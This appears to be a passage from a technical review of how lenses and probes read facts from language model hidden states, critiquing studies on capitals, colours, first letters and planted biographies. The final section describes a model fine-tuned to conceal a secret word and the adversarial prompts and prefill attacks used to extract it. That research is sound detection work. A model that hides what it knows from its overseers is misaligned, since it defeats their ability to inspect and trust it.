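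Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, tested how well a word's first token identifies the whole word. They took 500 words that are single tokens in five models and split each into two pieces, such as "air" and "port". They compared the first piece's direction in the Jacobian lens with the directions of all 500 complete words. The closest direction was that of the original word only 29% to 58% of the time, depending on the model.

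Concept Lens tries to recover the complete name of a concept. One example prompt is about the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. To answer "event horizon", the model presumably has to represent "black hole" first. At layer 24 of Llama 3.1 8B, the Jacobian lens ranks "black" eighth, but "black" could also be the start of "black coffee". Concept Lens has the model complete such tokens into candidate names. It then puts each candidate into a fixed, unrelated text, extracts a direction from the hidden states that follow, and compares that direction with the original hidden state.

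A correct completion is weak evidence that the hidden state contained the rest of the name, because the models completed the name correctly 89.9% of the time when given the prompt and the correct first token. When Gong and colleagues kept the candidates fixed and changed only the hidden state, the ranking of the candidates also changed. They also replaced one concept's direction with another's while the model was running. Depending on the model, the new concept's answer entered the top ten and the old one left it in 16% to 59% of trials, compared with less than 2% for random directions.

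Across 2,400 prompts, Concept Lens ranked the right concept in its top ten only 36.6% of the time with the Jacobian lens and 54.5% with a newer variant, the R-lens. When Gong and colleagues added the right concept to the candidates by hand, this rose to at least 80% on every model, so most misses occur because the method didn't propose the right name as a candidate. Gong and colleagues also acknowledge that the models may sometimes reach the answer without representing the expected concept.

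Long names can also make a researcher read the wrong hidden state. Many studies, including Gurnee and Tegmark's, read the state at the name's last token and assume that it represents the whole name. *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* (2025) tried to regenerate full names from that state alone and succeeded for 64% of them in one setup. Microsoft's Phi-2 regenerated 93% when it also had the surrounding text, but it could then copy the missing tokens from that text. A name's frequency affected success more than its length in tokens.

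### English words before a Chinese answer

A lens can also show the right concept in the wrong language. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, gave Llama 2 four French words with their Chinese translations and then a fifth French word, such as "fleur". The model correctly answered "花", but at intermediate layers the logit lens showed "flower". Neither word had noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. The probability of the English word then rose sharply, while that of the Chinese word spiked only in the last five layers.

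Wendler and colleagues ruled out the simplest explanation, which is that the vocabulary contains many more English words than Chinese ones. They used only Chinese words that are single tokens and have single-token English translations, 139 in all, so the lens could have shown either word. For German, French and Russian, they dropped words that begin with the same token as their English translation.

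A subtler bias remains, because every row of the unembedding matrix belongs to a token. If a state represented the idea of a flower in no particular language, the highest-scoring row could still be an English word. About 90% of Llama 2's training text was English and only 0.13% was Chinese, so the model's general concepts may well lie closer to the English rows. Wendler and colleagues prefer this explanation to the idea that the model translates into English and back, but a state closer to "flower" than to "花" is compatible with both.

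*Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) applied the logit lens to running text, such as a French passage Llama was generating about a boat on a lake. The decoded tokens were easier to interpret from the middle layers onward. Models trained on less English may show fewer English words in those layers, so searching for English words might not work equally well on every model.

Someone who looks only for "花" in the middle layers would miss a concept that already appears there as "flower". A tuned lens should reduce such misses, because it is trained to map the English-like state to the final Chinese answer. Wendler and colleagues avoided the tuned lens because this mapping would have removed the effect they wanted to study.

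### A relation that the prompt already names

*Density Field State Space Models* (Shinde, 2026) seems to show a large advantage for classifiers over the logit lens in Mamba-2, an architecture that uses a running state of fixed size instead of attention. Shinde compressed a 1.3-billion-parameter version and collected 445 factual prompts in 19 categories, including capitals, currencies and chemical elements. His classifier averages the hidden states in each category and assigns a new prompt to the category with the nearest average. It was 84% accurate at layer 1 and 94% at layer 3, where the logit lens showed fragments such as "dust" and "undle". By layer 33 the lens showed "located", "author" and "symbol".

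However, the prompt "The capital of France is" contains the word "capital", so a classifier that only counted words might also recognise the category. Shinde doesn't report such a baseline. His other results suggest that wording matters a great deal. At layer 2, the cosine similarity among prompts about continents, which all follow one template, was 0.554 higher than their similarity to other prompts. For physics prompts, whose wording varies, it was 0.066 lower. Shinde concludes that the early classification follows the template rather than the meaning.

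So the lens did miss information in the hidden state, but that information was the question supplied by the prompt rather than a stored fact. In the same model, the correct capital never ranked first at any layer, so a model can recognise a question about capitals without being able to answer it.

Shinde believes that the early layers work in an abstract space with no connection to the vocabulary. Fragments from a logit lens can't establish this, since a change of coordinates could also produce them. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (Oskin, 2026) provides better evidence that some features have no corresponding word. Oskin trained a transformer so that its units respond clearly to specific contexts, then used a tuned lens to read their outputs. Most units in the feed-forward layers were selective detectors, but only about half produced a recognisable category of words.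 The ones he couldn't name tended to represent abstract concepts.

### Attributes that nobody asked about

If no single token expresses a property, the scores of many tokens together may still reveal it. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues at Apple (2026) tested this with models that take both images and text. They showed the models computer-generated scenes of simple objects and asked for one-word answers to questions like "Is there a blue sphere in the image?" They then trained probes to predict properties of the scene, including ones the question didn't mention.

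Some probes received the full hidden state. Others received the tuned lens's scores for "Yes" and "No" at every layer, about 80 numbers in total for Llama 3.2 11B. The rest received the model's highest final output scores, either the top two or about 80, to match the number of lens scores. Accuracy here is averaged across the possible answers, with each answer counting equally however common it is.

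| Input to the probe, Llama 3.2 11B | Colour of the object (%) | Material (%) | Average error in the number of other objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the best layer | 78 | 78 | 0.73 |
| Tuned lens, two tokens at every layer | 66 | 66 | 1.32 |
| Top two output scores | 14 | 51 | 1.78 |
| About 80 top output scores | 75 | 65 | 1.18 |
| Baseline | 12 | 50 | 2.00 |

The top two output scores carry almost no information about colour or material, but 80 scores predict colour nearly as well as the hidden state does. Those 80 scores also predicted the number of other objects slightly better than the tuned lens's scores did, although none of the questions were about that number. Many commercial services show only the 20 highest scores for each answer. When Fedzechkina and colleagues simulated that limit, accuracy on colour fell from 75% to 33%.

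These results concern the content of images, not stored facts. The sphere's colour comes from the picture, so the experiment doesn't show whether output scores reveal information that is in the model's weights but not in the input.

Vocabulary projection can preserve information about a latitude such as 48.86, even though no single token stands for that number. In Llama 2 7B, the unembedding matrix has 32,000 rows and 4,096 columns. If the columns are linearly independent, the full list of 32,000 token scores determines the normalised hidden state exactly. A regression on those scores could then recover latitude about as well as a regression on the state itself. But it would need places with known latitudes for training, and some of the geography it recovers could come from those labels rather than from the model.

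## Capitals, object colours and first letters: the same states read by weaker and stronger decoders

Probes and lenses are hard to compare when every study uses different facts, models and scoring. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) applied a logit lens, a restricted tuned lens and a small neural network to the same hidden states. The network recovered some answers that neither lens showed. It also scored above 80% on object colours in every model, but the same network scored even higher when the colours were random.

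The six models are the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. The 12 tasks include naming capitals, translating English words into Spanish, forming plurals and giving a word's first letter. Each task has 60 to 95 items and eight prompt wordings, such as "The capital of Poland is" and "capital(Poland) =".

### Function vectors as a separate check

When a decoder finds nothing, either it has missed a stored fact or the model doesn't store it. To tell which, Nadaf used evidence that doesn't come from the decoder, in the form of function vectors. A function vector is a direction in the hidden states that represents a task, such as naming capitals. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) introduced the idea and built the vectors from the outputs of a few attention heads. Nadaf used a simpler method, averaging the last-token hidden states for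 15 countries, each preceded by five solved examples, and subtracting the average for the same countries without examples. Adding a multiple of this difference to the hidden state for "The capital of Poland is" should push the model towards naming the capital.

The vector is the same for every country, so it can't contain the link between Poland and Warsaw, and if the steered model answers "Warsaw", that link came from the weights. Llama base named 8% of capitals without examples. With the vector, it named 66.5% on average and 88% with the best wording. These two figures are somewhat optimistic because Nadaf chose the best layer and strength on the test prompts. But just leaving the five examples in the prompt gave 84%, so the model does store most of these capitals.

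A failure to steer is much weaker evidence. *Steering off Course* (2025) tested function vectors and two other steering methods on up to 36 models, and many of the models didn't improve at all.

Steering also doesn't show that the hidden states the decoders read contain the capital. Those states come from unsteered prompts without examples, on which Llama base usually failed to name the capital and may not have retrieved it.

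### Eleven pairs that the logit lens could not read

The lenses pass on a task and model if, at some layer, the first token of the right answer is among their ten highest-scoring tokens for more than 10% of items. The trained probe is a network with one hidden layer of 1,024 units and an output for every token in the model's vocabulary. Nadaf trained it on 80% of the items and tested it on the rest. To pass, the probe must score at least 10% and have a selectivity of at least 5 points over an identical network trained on random answers.

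The logit lens passed on 61 of the 72 pairs of task and model. The tuned lens added one, the network added five, and nothing passed on the remaining five. These are the 11 pairs that the logit lens failed on, with the steering accuracy for the best wording:

| Model and task | Logit lens (%) | Network (%) | Random labels (%) | Steering (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama base, capitals | 5.6 | 39.6 | 12.5 | 88 |
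| Llama base, categories ("a dog is an animal") | 2.3 | 44.1 | 18.4 | 40 |
| Llama instruct, first letters | 4.7 | 49.3 | 30.9 | 96 |
| Gemma instruct, first letters | 8.1 | 91.2 | 34.6 | 100 |
| Mistral instruct, capitals | 5.6 | 11.8 | 0.7 | 54 |
| Mistral base, capitalising a word | 7.1 | 25.0 | 17.6 | 6 |
| Llama base, first letters | 0.0 | 33.1 | 30.9 | 46 |
| Llama base, object colours | 2.4 | 82.4 | 88.2 | 48 |
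| Gemma instruct, object colours | 5.9 | 88.2 | 93.4 | 90 |
| Mistral instruct, object colours | 7.1 | 88.2 | 98.5 | 88 |
| Mistral instruct, synonyms | 9.1 | 4.9 | 4.2 | 44 |

The network passes for the first six. Nadaf's list of five omits capitalising on Mistral base, where steering failed, and includes first letters on Llama instruct. But first letters on Llama instruct is also the one pair the tuned lens adds, with 12.8%, so the counts reach 72 only if capitalising on Mistral base replaces it in the list of five.

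The logit lens's 61 passes are less impressive than they sound because the pass mark is only 10%. On first letters, it passed for Gemma base with 9 words out of 86 and failed for Gemma instruct with 7. Six of the passes come from a task about reversing the sentiment of a phrase. Nadaf used a two-way test for that task, with the same 10% pass mark, although random guessing would score 50%.

The tuned lens is much weaker than the one Belrose and colleagues designed. It can rescale each number in the hidden state and add a constant, but it can't combine one number with another. In version two of the toy model, where the capital is in the third number and "Paris" reads only the first, this lens would fail no matter how long it was trained. For Llama, it has about 8,000 trainable values per layer, while a full matrix would have 16.8 million. A failure with such a restricted lens is weaker negative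 evidence than a failure with a more flexible one, not stronger as Nadaf argues, because a full tuned lens might have succeeded.

### How to score 88% without reading a colour

For object colours, the network's accuracy was between 82% and 88% on all six models. The random-label network scored higher on every model, between 88% and 99%. Without this control, the study would have reported that the network succeeded on all six models.

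The scores are high because there are very few colours. Nadaf puts the number at about eight, and the network gets ten guesses. There are 85 objects, and 17 of them are in the test set. Suppose the network learns only that the answer is always a colour. It ignores the object and gives the same ranking every time, with the colours from its training data at the top. Ten places are enough for all of them, so it is right about every test object whose colour occurred in training and wrong about the others. If 15 of the 17 objects have such a colour, its accuracy is

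$$\frac{15}{17} = 88.2\%.$$

Four of the six models have exactly this score. The random-label network benefits in the same way, and it can score higher than the real one if the random assignment leaves fewer test colours out of the training data. With 1,000 equally common answers, the same approach would score only 1%.

So the control prevented an overreport, but the test couldn't have detected colours even if the hidden states contained them. A network that perfectly read every colour it had seen in training would also score 88.2%. Nadaf counts three of the colour pairs among the five that no decoder can read, but the data don't support this. Scoring only the network's first choice would be a better test, because always giving the same colour would then be right only as often as that colour occurs.

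The logit lens has a similar problem, and Nadaf ran no control for it. On Gemma base, the lens's top ten included the right colour for 72.9% of the objects, but a model may rank several common colours highly after "The color of a banana is", whatever the object. Steering is also a weaker check here, since a vector that always produced "green" would give the right answer for every green object.

### Capitals that were not in the training labels

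The network had to name the capitals of countries that Nadaf had left out of its training data. It has an output for every token but, like any probe, it can learn an answer only from training examples that have that answer. If Poland is in the test set and no other capital begins with the same token as "Warsaw", the network cannot learn that answer.

This seems to have happened on Gemma base. The logit lens had the right capital in its top ten for 93.3% of countries, and the network had it for none. On both Gemma models, the network also scored zero for plurals, past tenses and Spanish translations, where nearly every item has its own answer, while the logit lens scored between 31% and 90%. By Nadaf's pass mark, the network alone passes on only 26 of the 72 pairs. The network is more expressive than the lenses, but it can give only answers it has seen.

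On Llama base, the network was right on 39.6% of the test prompts, or 57 of 144. The prompts cover 18 countries in eight wordings each. Seven countries could contribute at most 56 correct answers, so the network must have answered at least one prompt correctly for at least eight countries.

Shared first tokens, such as the "San" of San Salvador and San José, are the most likely explanation. The network might learn, for instance, that "San" is a good guess for countries in Central America, a guess that needs only the country's name. The score peaks at layer 2 of 32, and it would be surprising if the model had already retrieved the capital by then.

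This explanation has two problems. Nadaf says that the first token of every answer identifies that answer in all three tokenizers. If that were strictly true, no two capitals would share a first token and the network should have scored close to zero, as it did on Gemma. Mistral also has a much smaller vocabulary than Llama, so more of its capitals should share first tokens, but the network scored only 9.0% and 11.8% on the two Mistral models. Nadaf doesn't list the tokens, so the explanation remains untested. Scoring only the capitals whose first token doesn't occur in the training labels would test it.

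The selectivity of 27 points doesn't rule out the possibility that the network only learned which first tokens are common. The control draws each country's random label uniformly from the task's set of labels. If that set lists each distinct token once, a first token that several capitals share is no more common in the control than any other. A network that only learned token frequencies would then do better on the real labels than on the random ones.

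The logit lens's 5.6% on Llama base comes from layer 32, the last layer, where the lens is the model's own output step. The score is low because the capital's first token was rarely among the model's ten most likely next tokens, which fits the model's 8% accuracy on these prompts.

After steering, the model answered correctly up to 88% of the time, but the lens still found the capital for at most 7.8% of countries at any later layer. Nadaf concludes that steering works through pathways that the unembedding matrix can't decode. That can't be true of the last layer, because the model uses that matrix to produce its answers. The two figures probably measure different things. Steering counts as successful if the capital appears anywhere in the next five tokens, so "the city of Warsaw" is correct, but the lens checks only the first token. The gap is therefore not good evidence that the lens couldn't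 decode the answer.

### First letters and the choice of token

The network's clearest success is on first letters in Gemma instruct, where it scored 91.2% and the logit lens scored 8.1%. A word such as "apple" usually reaches the model as a single token, so the model can't read the first letter from the prompt and must have learned how the word is spelled. The random-label network scored 34.6%, close to the 38.5% that ten guesses among 26 equally common letters would give. Letters recur across words, so this test avoids the problem with capitals, and a selectivity of 57 points is strong evidence that the hidden state contains the letter.

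Nadaf concludes that the letter lies in a direction that the unembedding matrix can't read. But Nadaf checked the lens's output only for the letter without a space in front of it. After "The first letter of apple is", a model would normally write a space and then the letter, and the tokenizers use different tokens for "A" with a space, "A" without one, and the lowercase letter. The lens may therefore have shown the letter in a form that Nadaf didn't count, while the network could learn to map that form to the one he counted. The network's score peaks at layer 38 of 42, where we would expect the model to be preparing to write the letter.

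The steering scores for letters are doubtful as well. An answer counts as correct if it contains the letter anywhere in its first three tokens. Nadaf mentions case only for the capitalising task, so the scoring presumably ignores it elsewhere, and a model that just repeated "apple" would then be marked correct. Giving Gemma instruct five solved examples lowered its accuracy from 41% to 15%, which is hard to explain if the score measures whether the model knows the letter.

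Nadaf also says that the answers only the network recovered are encoded non-linearly. But the study didn't include an ordinary linear probe, which might have recovered them too.

Of the five pairs that no decoder could read, three are the colour pairs, where the test couldn't have succeeded. The fourth is synonyms, where most of the right answers would have been new to the network, as with capitals. The fifth, first letters on Llama base, was the only fair test of the network, which scored 33.1% there and 30.9% on random labels. The failure of all three decoders is therefore informative only for this pair.

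### A linear map for each relation

The network failed on new capitals because it had to learn its answers from labels. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, avoid this with a method that needs about eight examples per relation and can still output any token. It approximates what the model itself does between the hidden state at the subject, $s$, and the final hidden state, $F(s)$, in a prompt that asks for the relation. Near one example $s_0$, the approximation is

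$$F(s) \approx F(s_0) + J(s - s_0),$$

where the matrix $J$, called the Jacobian, contains the rate at which each number in the final state changes with each number in $s$. Hernandez and colleagues average this over the eight examples, which gives a matrix $W$ and a constant vector $b$ for the relation. To read the hidden state of a new subject, they compute

$$\beta W s + b$$

and apply the model's output step. The factor $\beta$ is there because $W$ alone underestimates how much the output changes. They set it to 2.25 for GPT-J, a model from 2021 with six billion parameters.

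In the toy model where a later layer adds the third number to the first, $W$ is the matrix that the tuned lens would have to learn, but $W$ needs no training. The eight examples show the model which relation is meant and determine where to measure the rates of change. The map isn't fitted to their answers, so it can produce "Warsaw" even if no example mentions it. A linear regression fitted to the same eight examples did worse.

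Hernandez and colleagues tested 47 relations, using only facts that the model answers correctly. They measured how often the map's top token matched the model's own.

| Relation | Different answers | Agreement with GPT-J (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Capital of a country | 24 | 88 |
| Outside colour of a fruit | 9 | 78 |
| First letter of a word | 25 | 58 |
| Headquarters of a company | 163 | 21 |
| Mother of a person | 962 | 14 |
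| Chief executive of a company | 287 | 6 |

Agreement was above 60% for almost half the relations. To check whether the model uses the information the map reads, the researchers inverted the map to calculate a change to the subject's state that should produce a different answer, then made that change while the model was running. For capitals, GPT-J gave the new answer 99% of the time.

The same map can also decode any hidden state in a text, and Hernandez and colleagues call this an attribute lens. On the phrase "Bill Bradley was a", the lens for sports gives basketball and the lens for universities gives Princeton, from the same hidden states. Both are correct for Bradley, a senator who used to play basketball.

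The attribute lens can find facts that the model stores but doesn't output. Hernandez and colleagues wrote 11,891 prompts that state a falsehood twice, such as "The capital city of England is Oslo", and then start the sentence again. GPT-J's top token was correct in only 2% of cases. At the last mention of the subject, the attribute lens ranked the correct answer first in 54% of cases and in the top three in 71%. When the prompts stated the falsehood once and then asked the model to repeat it exactly, the model was correct in 3% of cases and the attribute lens in 63%.

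GPT-J gets these facts right without the distraction, so its weights do store them. It's less clear that the subject's hidden state already contains them. The best layer for capitals was layer 3, and $W$ summarises everything the later layers do, so the map itself may turn "England" into "London", as a tuned lens can. The maps did much worse on the subject's initial token vector, so some processing by the early layers is still necessary.

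### Later tests of the linear maps

One of these maps can give a correct answer without reading the relation it was built for. *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (2025) applied maps built for one relation to others. Its maps for the inside and outside colours of fruit agreed with the model only about 30% of the time, but swapping them made little difference. The paper concludes that such maps mostly extract broad properties, such as a colour or a country. If so, reading "red" from the outside-colour map shows that the model associates the fruit with red, but not that it stores red as the colour of the skin.

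In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on OLMo 3 7B, a recent open model. Agreement was 7.5% for people's fathers and 87.5% for capitals, though the test for capitals used fewer than ten countries. They then tested the map for capitals on 22 countries whose capital isn't their largest city, choosing countries for which the model knows both cities. The map got 12 right. Its mistakes included Geneva for Switzerland and Paris for both Morocco and Ivory Coast, so it sometimes outputs a city that is only associated with the country.

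The 12 correct answers are better evidence than the 87.5%, because a map that always output the best-known city would often fail on these countries. Rohweder and colleagues also combined the constant $b$ for capitals with the matrix $W$ for largest cities. This combination still gave 12 correct capitals, while the constant alone gave none. The constant seems to mostly specify the relation, while $W$ adds what the model associates with the country.

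Having few possible answers can inflate these scores, as it did with Nadaf's colours. For the gender of a first name, there are only two possible answers, so the map can agree with the model by elimination. For universities, the model's answer was just "University" for 54 of 91 people, so the map could agree with it without identifying any institution. Two relations about presidents, their years of birth and election, at first showed perfect agreement because the tokenizer had put a separate space token before each year, and both the map and the model were predicting the space. After Rohweder and colleagues moved the space into the prompt, agreement fell to 74% and 79%.

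They also found that they could partly predict where the maps would work without using the relation. They built a similar map from the neutral prompt "France is known for" and checked how highly it ranked the model's answers to specific questions. Across 28 relations, this ranking correlated with the agreement scores at 0.74. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (2026) compared the method with a trained linear probe for relations and found largely linear structure, especially for verb tenses. According to Rohweder and colleagues, that study also found that the linearity varies with the model, the layer and the phrasing.

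A linear map can therefore miss a fact even when the model can state it. When Hernandez and colleagues prompted GPT-J, it correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, but none of the linear methods they tried matched its answers more than 6% of the time.

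## Facts planted during training: invented biographies and a secret word

Researchers can rarely check exactly what a language model read about a capital or a chief executive. When a method finds no trace of a fact, it is therefore hard to tell whether the method missed it or the model never learned it. Some researchers avoid this problem by inventing facts and training models on them. In one experiment, a model reproduced invented biographies almost perfectly, but a probe could not find a person's employer until the text was about to state it. In another, the logit lens showed a secret word that researchers had trained a model never to write.

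### A hundred thousand invented people

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained small models similar to GPT-2 from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Anya Briar Forger, for example, was born on October 2, 1996, in Princeton, studied communications at MIT, and worked for Meta in Menlo Park. A program chose each attribute randomly and independently, except that people always worked in the city where their employer had its headquarters. The names therefore give no clues about the other attributes, unlike Daniel Ceccaldi's Italian-sounding name, which led BERT to a wrong prediction about him.

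In the simplest version, Allen-Zhu and Li trained the model for 540 passes on one six-sentence biography per person, with the attributes always in the same order. It learned to predict the first token of each attribute with over 99% accuracy. They then fine-tuned it on questions about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", and tested it on questions about the other half. It answered only 9.7% of these questions correctly. It did best on birth dates, at 33%, probably because the birth date always came straight after the name. A model more than five times as large, trained for 1,350 passes, also failed.

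Another model saw five biographies of each person, with varied wording and the sentences in random order. After fine-tuning on questions about half the people, it correctly answered 96.6% of the questions about the other half. Accuracy was 41% with rewording but no shuffling, and 70% when the same six sentences were shuffled five times without rewording.

### P-probing: when the employer becomes readable

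To explain the difference, Allen-Zhu and Li probed the models after this first stage of training. Their position-based method, P-probing, takes the last layer's hidden state at six points in a biography, each just before an attribute. At each point, a linear classifier predicts the attributes still to come. If the model links Anya directly to Meta, the classifier should predict her employer long before it appears in the text.

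The table shows how often the probe predicted the first token of the employer's name. Always giving the most common token would score 1.5%.

| Biographies in the training text | Before 2nd attribute (%) | Before 3rd (%) | Before 4th (%) | Before 5th (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One per person | 1.2 | 1.3 | 2.4 | 99.5 |
| Two wordings, same order | 3.8 | 8.4 | 34.6 | 99.3 |
| Two wordings, same order, full name in every sentence | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 100 |
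| Five wordings, shuffled | 99.9 | 99.9 | 100 | 100 |

In the first three rows, the employer is always the fifth attribute. When the model has been trained on a single biography per person, the probe does little better than guessing the employer until the text reaches a phrase like "She had a professional role at", and then it is almost always right. Allen-Zhu and Li think the model has tied each attribute to all the text before it, as if Anya's birthday and university implied that she works for Meta. That is enough to reproduce the biography but not to answer a question that gives only her name. In Calderon and colleagues' terms, the model has encoded the fact but doesn't know it.

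The low scores would be weak evidence on their own, because the probe could be reading the wrong hidden state. A state used to predict Anya's major doesn't have to encode her employer. The failure after fine-tuning is more convincing, because there the task required the model to retrieve the fact.

The high scores are easier to trust because the probe scored well on only one of the two models. Both were trained on biographies of the same people, so a probe that had learned the employers from its labels or from the names would have scored well on both. The model with one biography per person therefore serves the same purpose as a random-model control.

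### A probe that also changes the input

The P-probe is not quite linear, because it also makes a small change to the model's token vectors. It computes

$$p(y) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(A\,h_i(E + UV^\top) + b\big)$$

where $E$ is the matrix of token vectors and $h_i(\cdot)$ is the last-layer state at position $i$ when the model runs on the given vectors. $U$ has two columns with one number per token, and $V$ has two columns with 768 numbers each. Training can therefore move every token's vector, but only along two directions that all tokens share. With GPT-2's vocabulary, this adds 2 × (50,257 + 768) = 102,050 trainable numbers. All the layers above stay frozen.

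Allen-Zhu and Li added this change because the model had learned to predict the next token, which is a different task from the probe's. They train a separate change for each attribute, so it may act like a prompt that makes the frozen layers retrieve, for example, the employer. If so, a high score is good evidence that the weights store the fact and that it can be retrieved from the name, but weaker evidence that the original hidden state contained it.

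The change is unlikely to supply the answers itself. The program drew first names from a list of 400 and surnames from a list of 1,000, so about 250 people share each first name and 100 share each surname. Changing the vector for "Anya" affects everyone with that name, and their employers are unrelated. Allen-Zhu and Li also added small trainable changes to the attention layers, but this didn't significantly improve the low scores.

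### Q-probing: the name alone

P-probing gives the model part of a biography, which may help it retrieve the fact. The query-based method, Q-probing, gives the model only the full name between a start marker and an end marker, and reads the last layer at the end marker. This input is less like the training text, so Allen-Zhu and Li allow the token vectors to move along 16 directions instead of two, which requires about 816,000 trainable numbers.

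Q-probing accuracy closely followed accuracy in answering questions after fine-tuning, so a probe on the name can indicate whether fine-tuning will make a fact available.

P-probing can give higher accuracy than question answering. When each person had one biography with the sentences in random order, P-probing identified the employer's first token 21.4% of the time before any attribute had appeared. After fine-tuning, the same kind of model answered only 4.4% of questions correctly across the six attributes. The tasks differ, since P-probing needs only the first token and can use the opening words of a biography.

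Training text about other people can also affect whether a model links a person's name to a fact. Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 people to the training data, each with five varied biographies, and fine-tuned the model only on questions about these added people. Accuracy on questions about the original people rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although their biographies hadn't changed. Both kinds of probe indicated that the model now linked the original people's attributes more directly to their names. Training on the varied biographies seems to have taught the model a general way of storing facts about people.

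Even with varied biographies, a model trained like BERT, by filling in blanks, did well on birth dates and majors but badly on the other attributes. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that it learns to predict "Bellevue" from the adjacent state abbreviation, so training does little to link the city to the person.

### What a lens would show at the same positions

The probes use the last layer, where a lens is the model's own output step, so we can infer most of what a lens would show there. It would show the university just before the university appears in the text, and the employer only when the employer comes next. It would be right over 99% of the time for both the model that can answer questions and the one that can't, so it wouldn't show the difference that P-probing found.

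The lens might reveal more at a middle layer. As described in the first section, tokens connected with a subject often rank high at the subject's last token, so "Meta" might rank high at "Forger" in the model trained on five biographies per person. The lens could also be used on a new prompt, "Anya Briar Forger worked at", where the model has to give the employer straight after the name. I expect the model trained on only one biography per person to do badly on this prompt.

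Shared first tokens would again be a problem for some attributes. Always guessing the most common first token is right for 37% of the universities, presumably because so many names begin with "University".

### When a fact first appears during training

A last-layer lens detects a fact as soon as the model can complete the sentence it was trained on, but a probe given only the name may detect it much later or never. The order in which the methods detect a fact therefore depends partly on the training text.

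Allen-Zhu and Li tracked the model's outputs during training when they mixed questions about half of the people in with the biographies from the start. The model first learned to answer those questions, then to complete the same people's biographies. It next learned the biographies of the other half, and finally learned to answer questions about them, eventually with 86.6% accuracy.

*How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) added passages of invented facts to the training data of partly trained models. It then tracked the log-probability of the correct answers when the models were tested on the exact wording, on paraphrases, and on conclusions drawn from several sentences. It also measured how much of the improvement remained after further training.

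These experiments track when the fact appears in the model's output, but not the training step at which a probe or an intermediate-layer lens first detects it. Measuring that would require applying both methods to a series of saved checkpoints. The logit lens could be used unchanged on each checkpoint, but the probe would need to be refitted because the hidden states' coordinates may shift during training.

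### Real facts in a searchable training text

Researchers can also leave the training unchanged and search the training text afterwards. Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this in *LUMOS* with OLMo 2, a family of models whose developers published the training data. They counted how often each entity's name occurred and had another model write multiple-choice questions from the passages. The rare entities in their comparison occurred exactly once.

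Ye and colleagues report that the 7-billion-parameter model encodes rare facts with 84% separability but gives the right answer only 54% of the time. These numbers measure different things. The 54% is the model's accuracy on four-option questions, averaged over 11 answers to each question, ten of them sampled at random. For the 84%, they trained a linear probe to tell right answers from wrong ones, then averaged its probabilities for the right answers only. A probe that gave every answer a probability of 0.84, right or wrong, would also score 84%.

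The score is also strange for a measure of stored knowledge. In the 32-billion-parameter model, it is higher for rare entities (84%) than for common ones (72%), although the model answers only 68% of the rare questions correctly and 92% of the common ones. Ye and colleagues warn against comparing the absolute values and rely on how the conditions rank within each measure, but the ranking is still based on a score that ignores how the probe treats wrong answers.

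The second probe gives a fairer comparison because, like the model, it chooses among all four options, picking the one it scores highest. The table lists rare entities alongside questions about events after March 25, 2025, which the models cannot have read about.

| OLMo 2 model and questions | Model's answers (%) | Probe's choice (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, rare entities | 53.6 | 75.7 | 22 |
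| 7B, later events | 47.5 | 67.1 | 20 |
| 13B, rare entities | 60.9 | 77.5 | 17 |
| 13B, later events | 52.6 | 74.8 | 22 |
| 32B, rare entities | 68.2 | 79.4 | 11 |
| 32B, later events | 60.5 | 75.0 | 14 |

As Ye and colleagues say, the probe clearly outperforms the model on the rare entities, and the gap narrows with model size. But the gap is about as large for events the models never read about, where it can't come from a fact that the model learned from a report of the event and failed to express. Ye and colleagues point out that earlier knowledge may be enough to answer some of these questions. The probe may also have learned what a plausible answer looks like. A classifier given only the text of the questions and options would help test this. On a separate set of recent news questions, the gap was smaller, at 4 to 13 points.

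These results come from the paper's appendix. The main analysis leaves out every recent question that any of the three models answered correctly even once in 11 attempts. This removes questions that the models can answer from older knowledge, but it also makes the remaining ones unusually hard. For the 7B model, the linear probe's score on later events falls from 81% to 64% after this filtering, so part of the contrast between familiar and unfamiliar material comes from the filtering itself.

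Random sampling and question format probably explain some of the gap too. With five worked examples in the prompt, the 7B model's accuracy on rare entities rose from 54% to 63%.

### A secret word

The lens is most likely to detect a planted fact when the fact is a single word that the model uses constantly. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B to play a guessing game based on Taboo. Each copy gives hints about its own secret word, such as "smile", without ever writing it or confirming a correct guess. The training conversations contained only hints and wrong guesses, so the model had to infer the word.

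The researchers applied the logit lens at layer 32 of 42, where they had often seen the secret word appear. They averaged each token's probability over the model's whole reply and dropped any token in the reply itself. They then looked at the top one or five tokens for each of ten prompts.

| Method | Models with at least one hit (%) | Correct over all prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the word | 0 | 0 |
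| Adversarial prompts | 17.5 | 2.4 |
| Starting the reply with "My secret word is", before the game | 15 | 2 |
| The same, after three turns of the game | 70 | 57.5 |
| A second model guessing from the hints | 95 | 54.5 |
| Logit lens, top token | 35 | 16.5 |
| Logit lens, top five tokens | 75 | 35 |

The lens did better than asking the model, but another language model that only read the hints did better than both. The lens's 75% is also based on five guesses per prompt, while the other methods had one.

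The hints also create a risk of overreporting. If a reply describes a facial expression that shows happiness, any competent model reading it might represent "smile", so finding that representation midway through the reply doesn't show that fine-tuning put it there.

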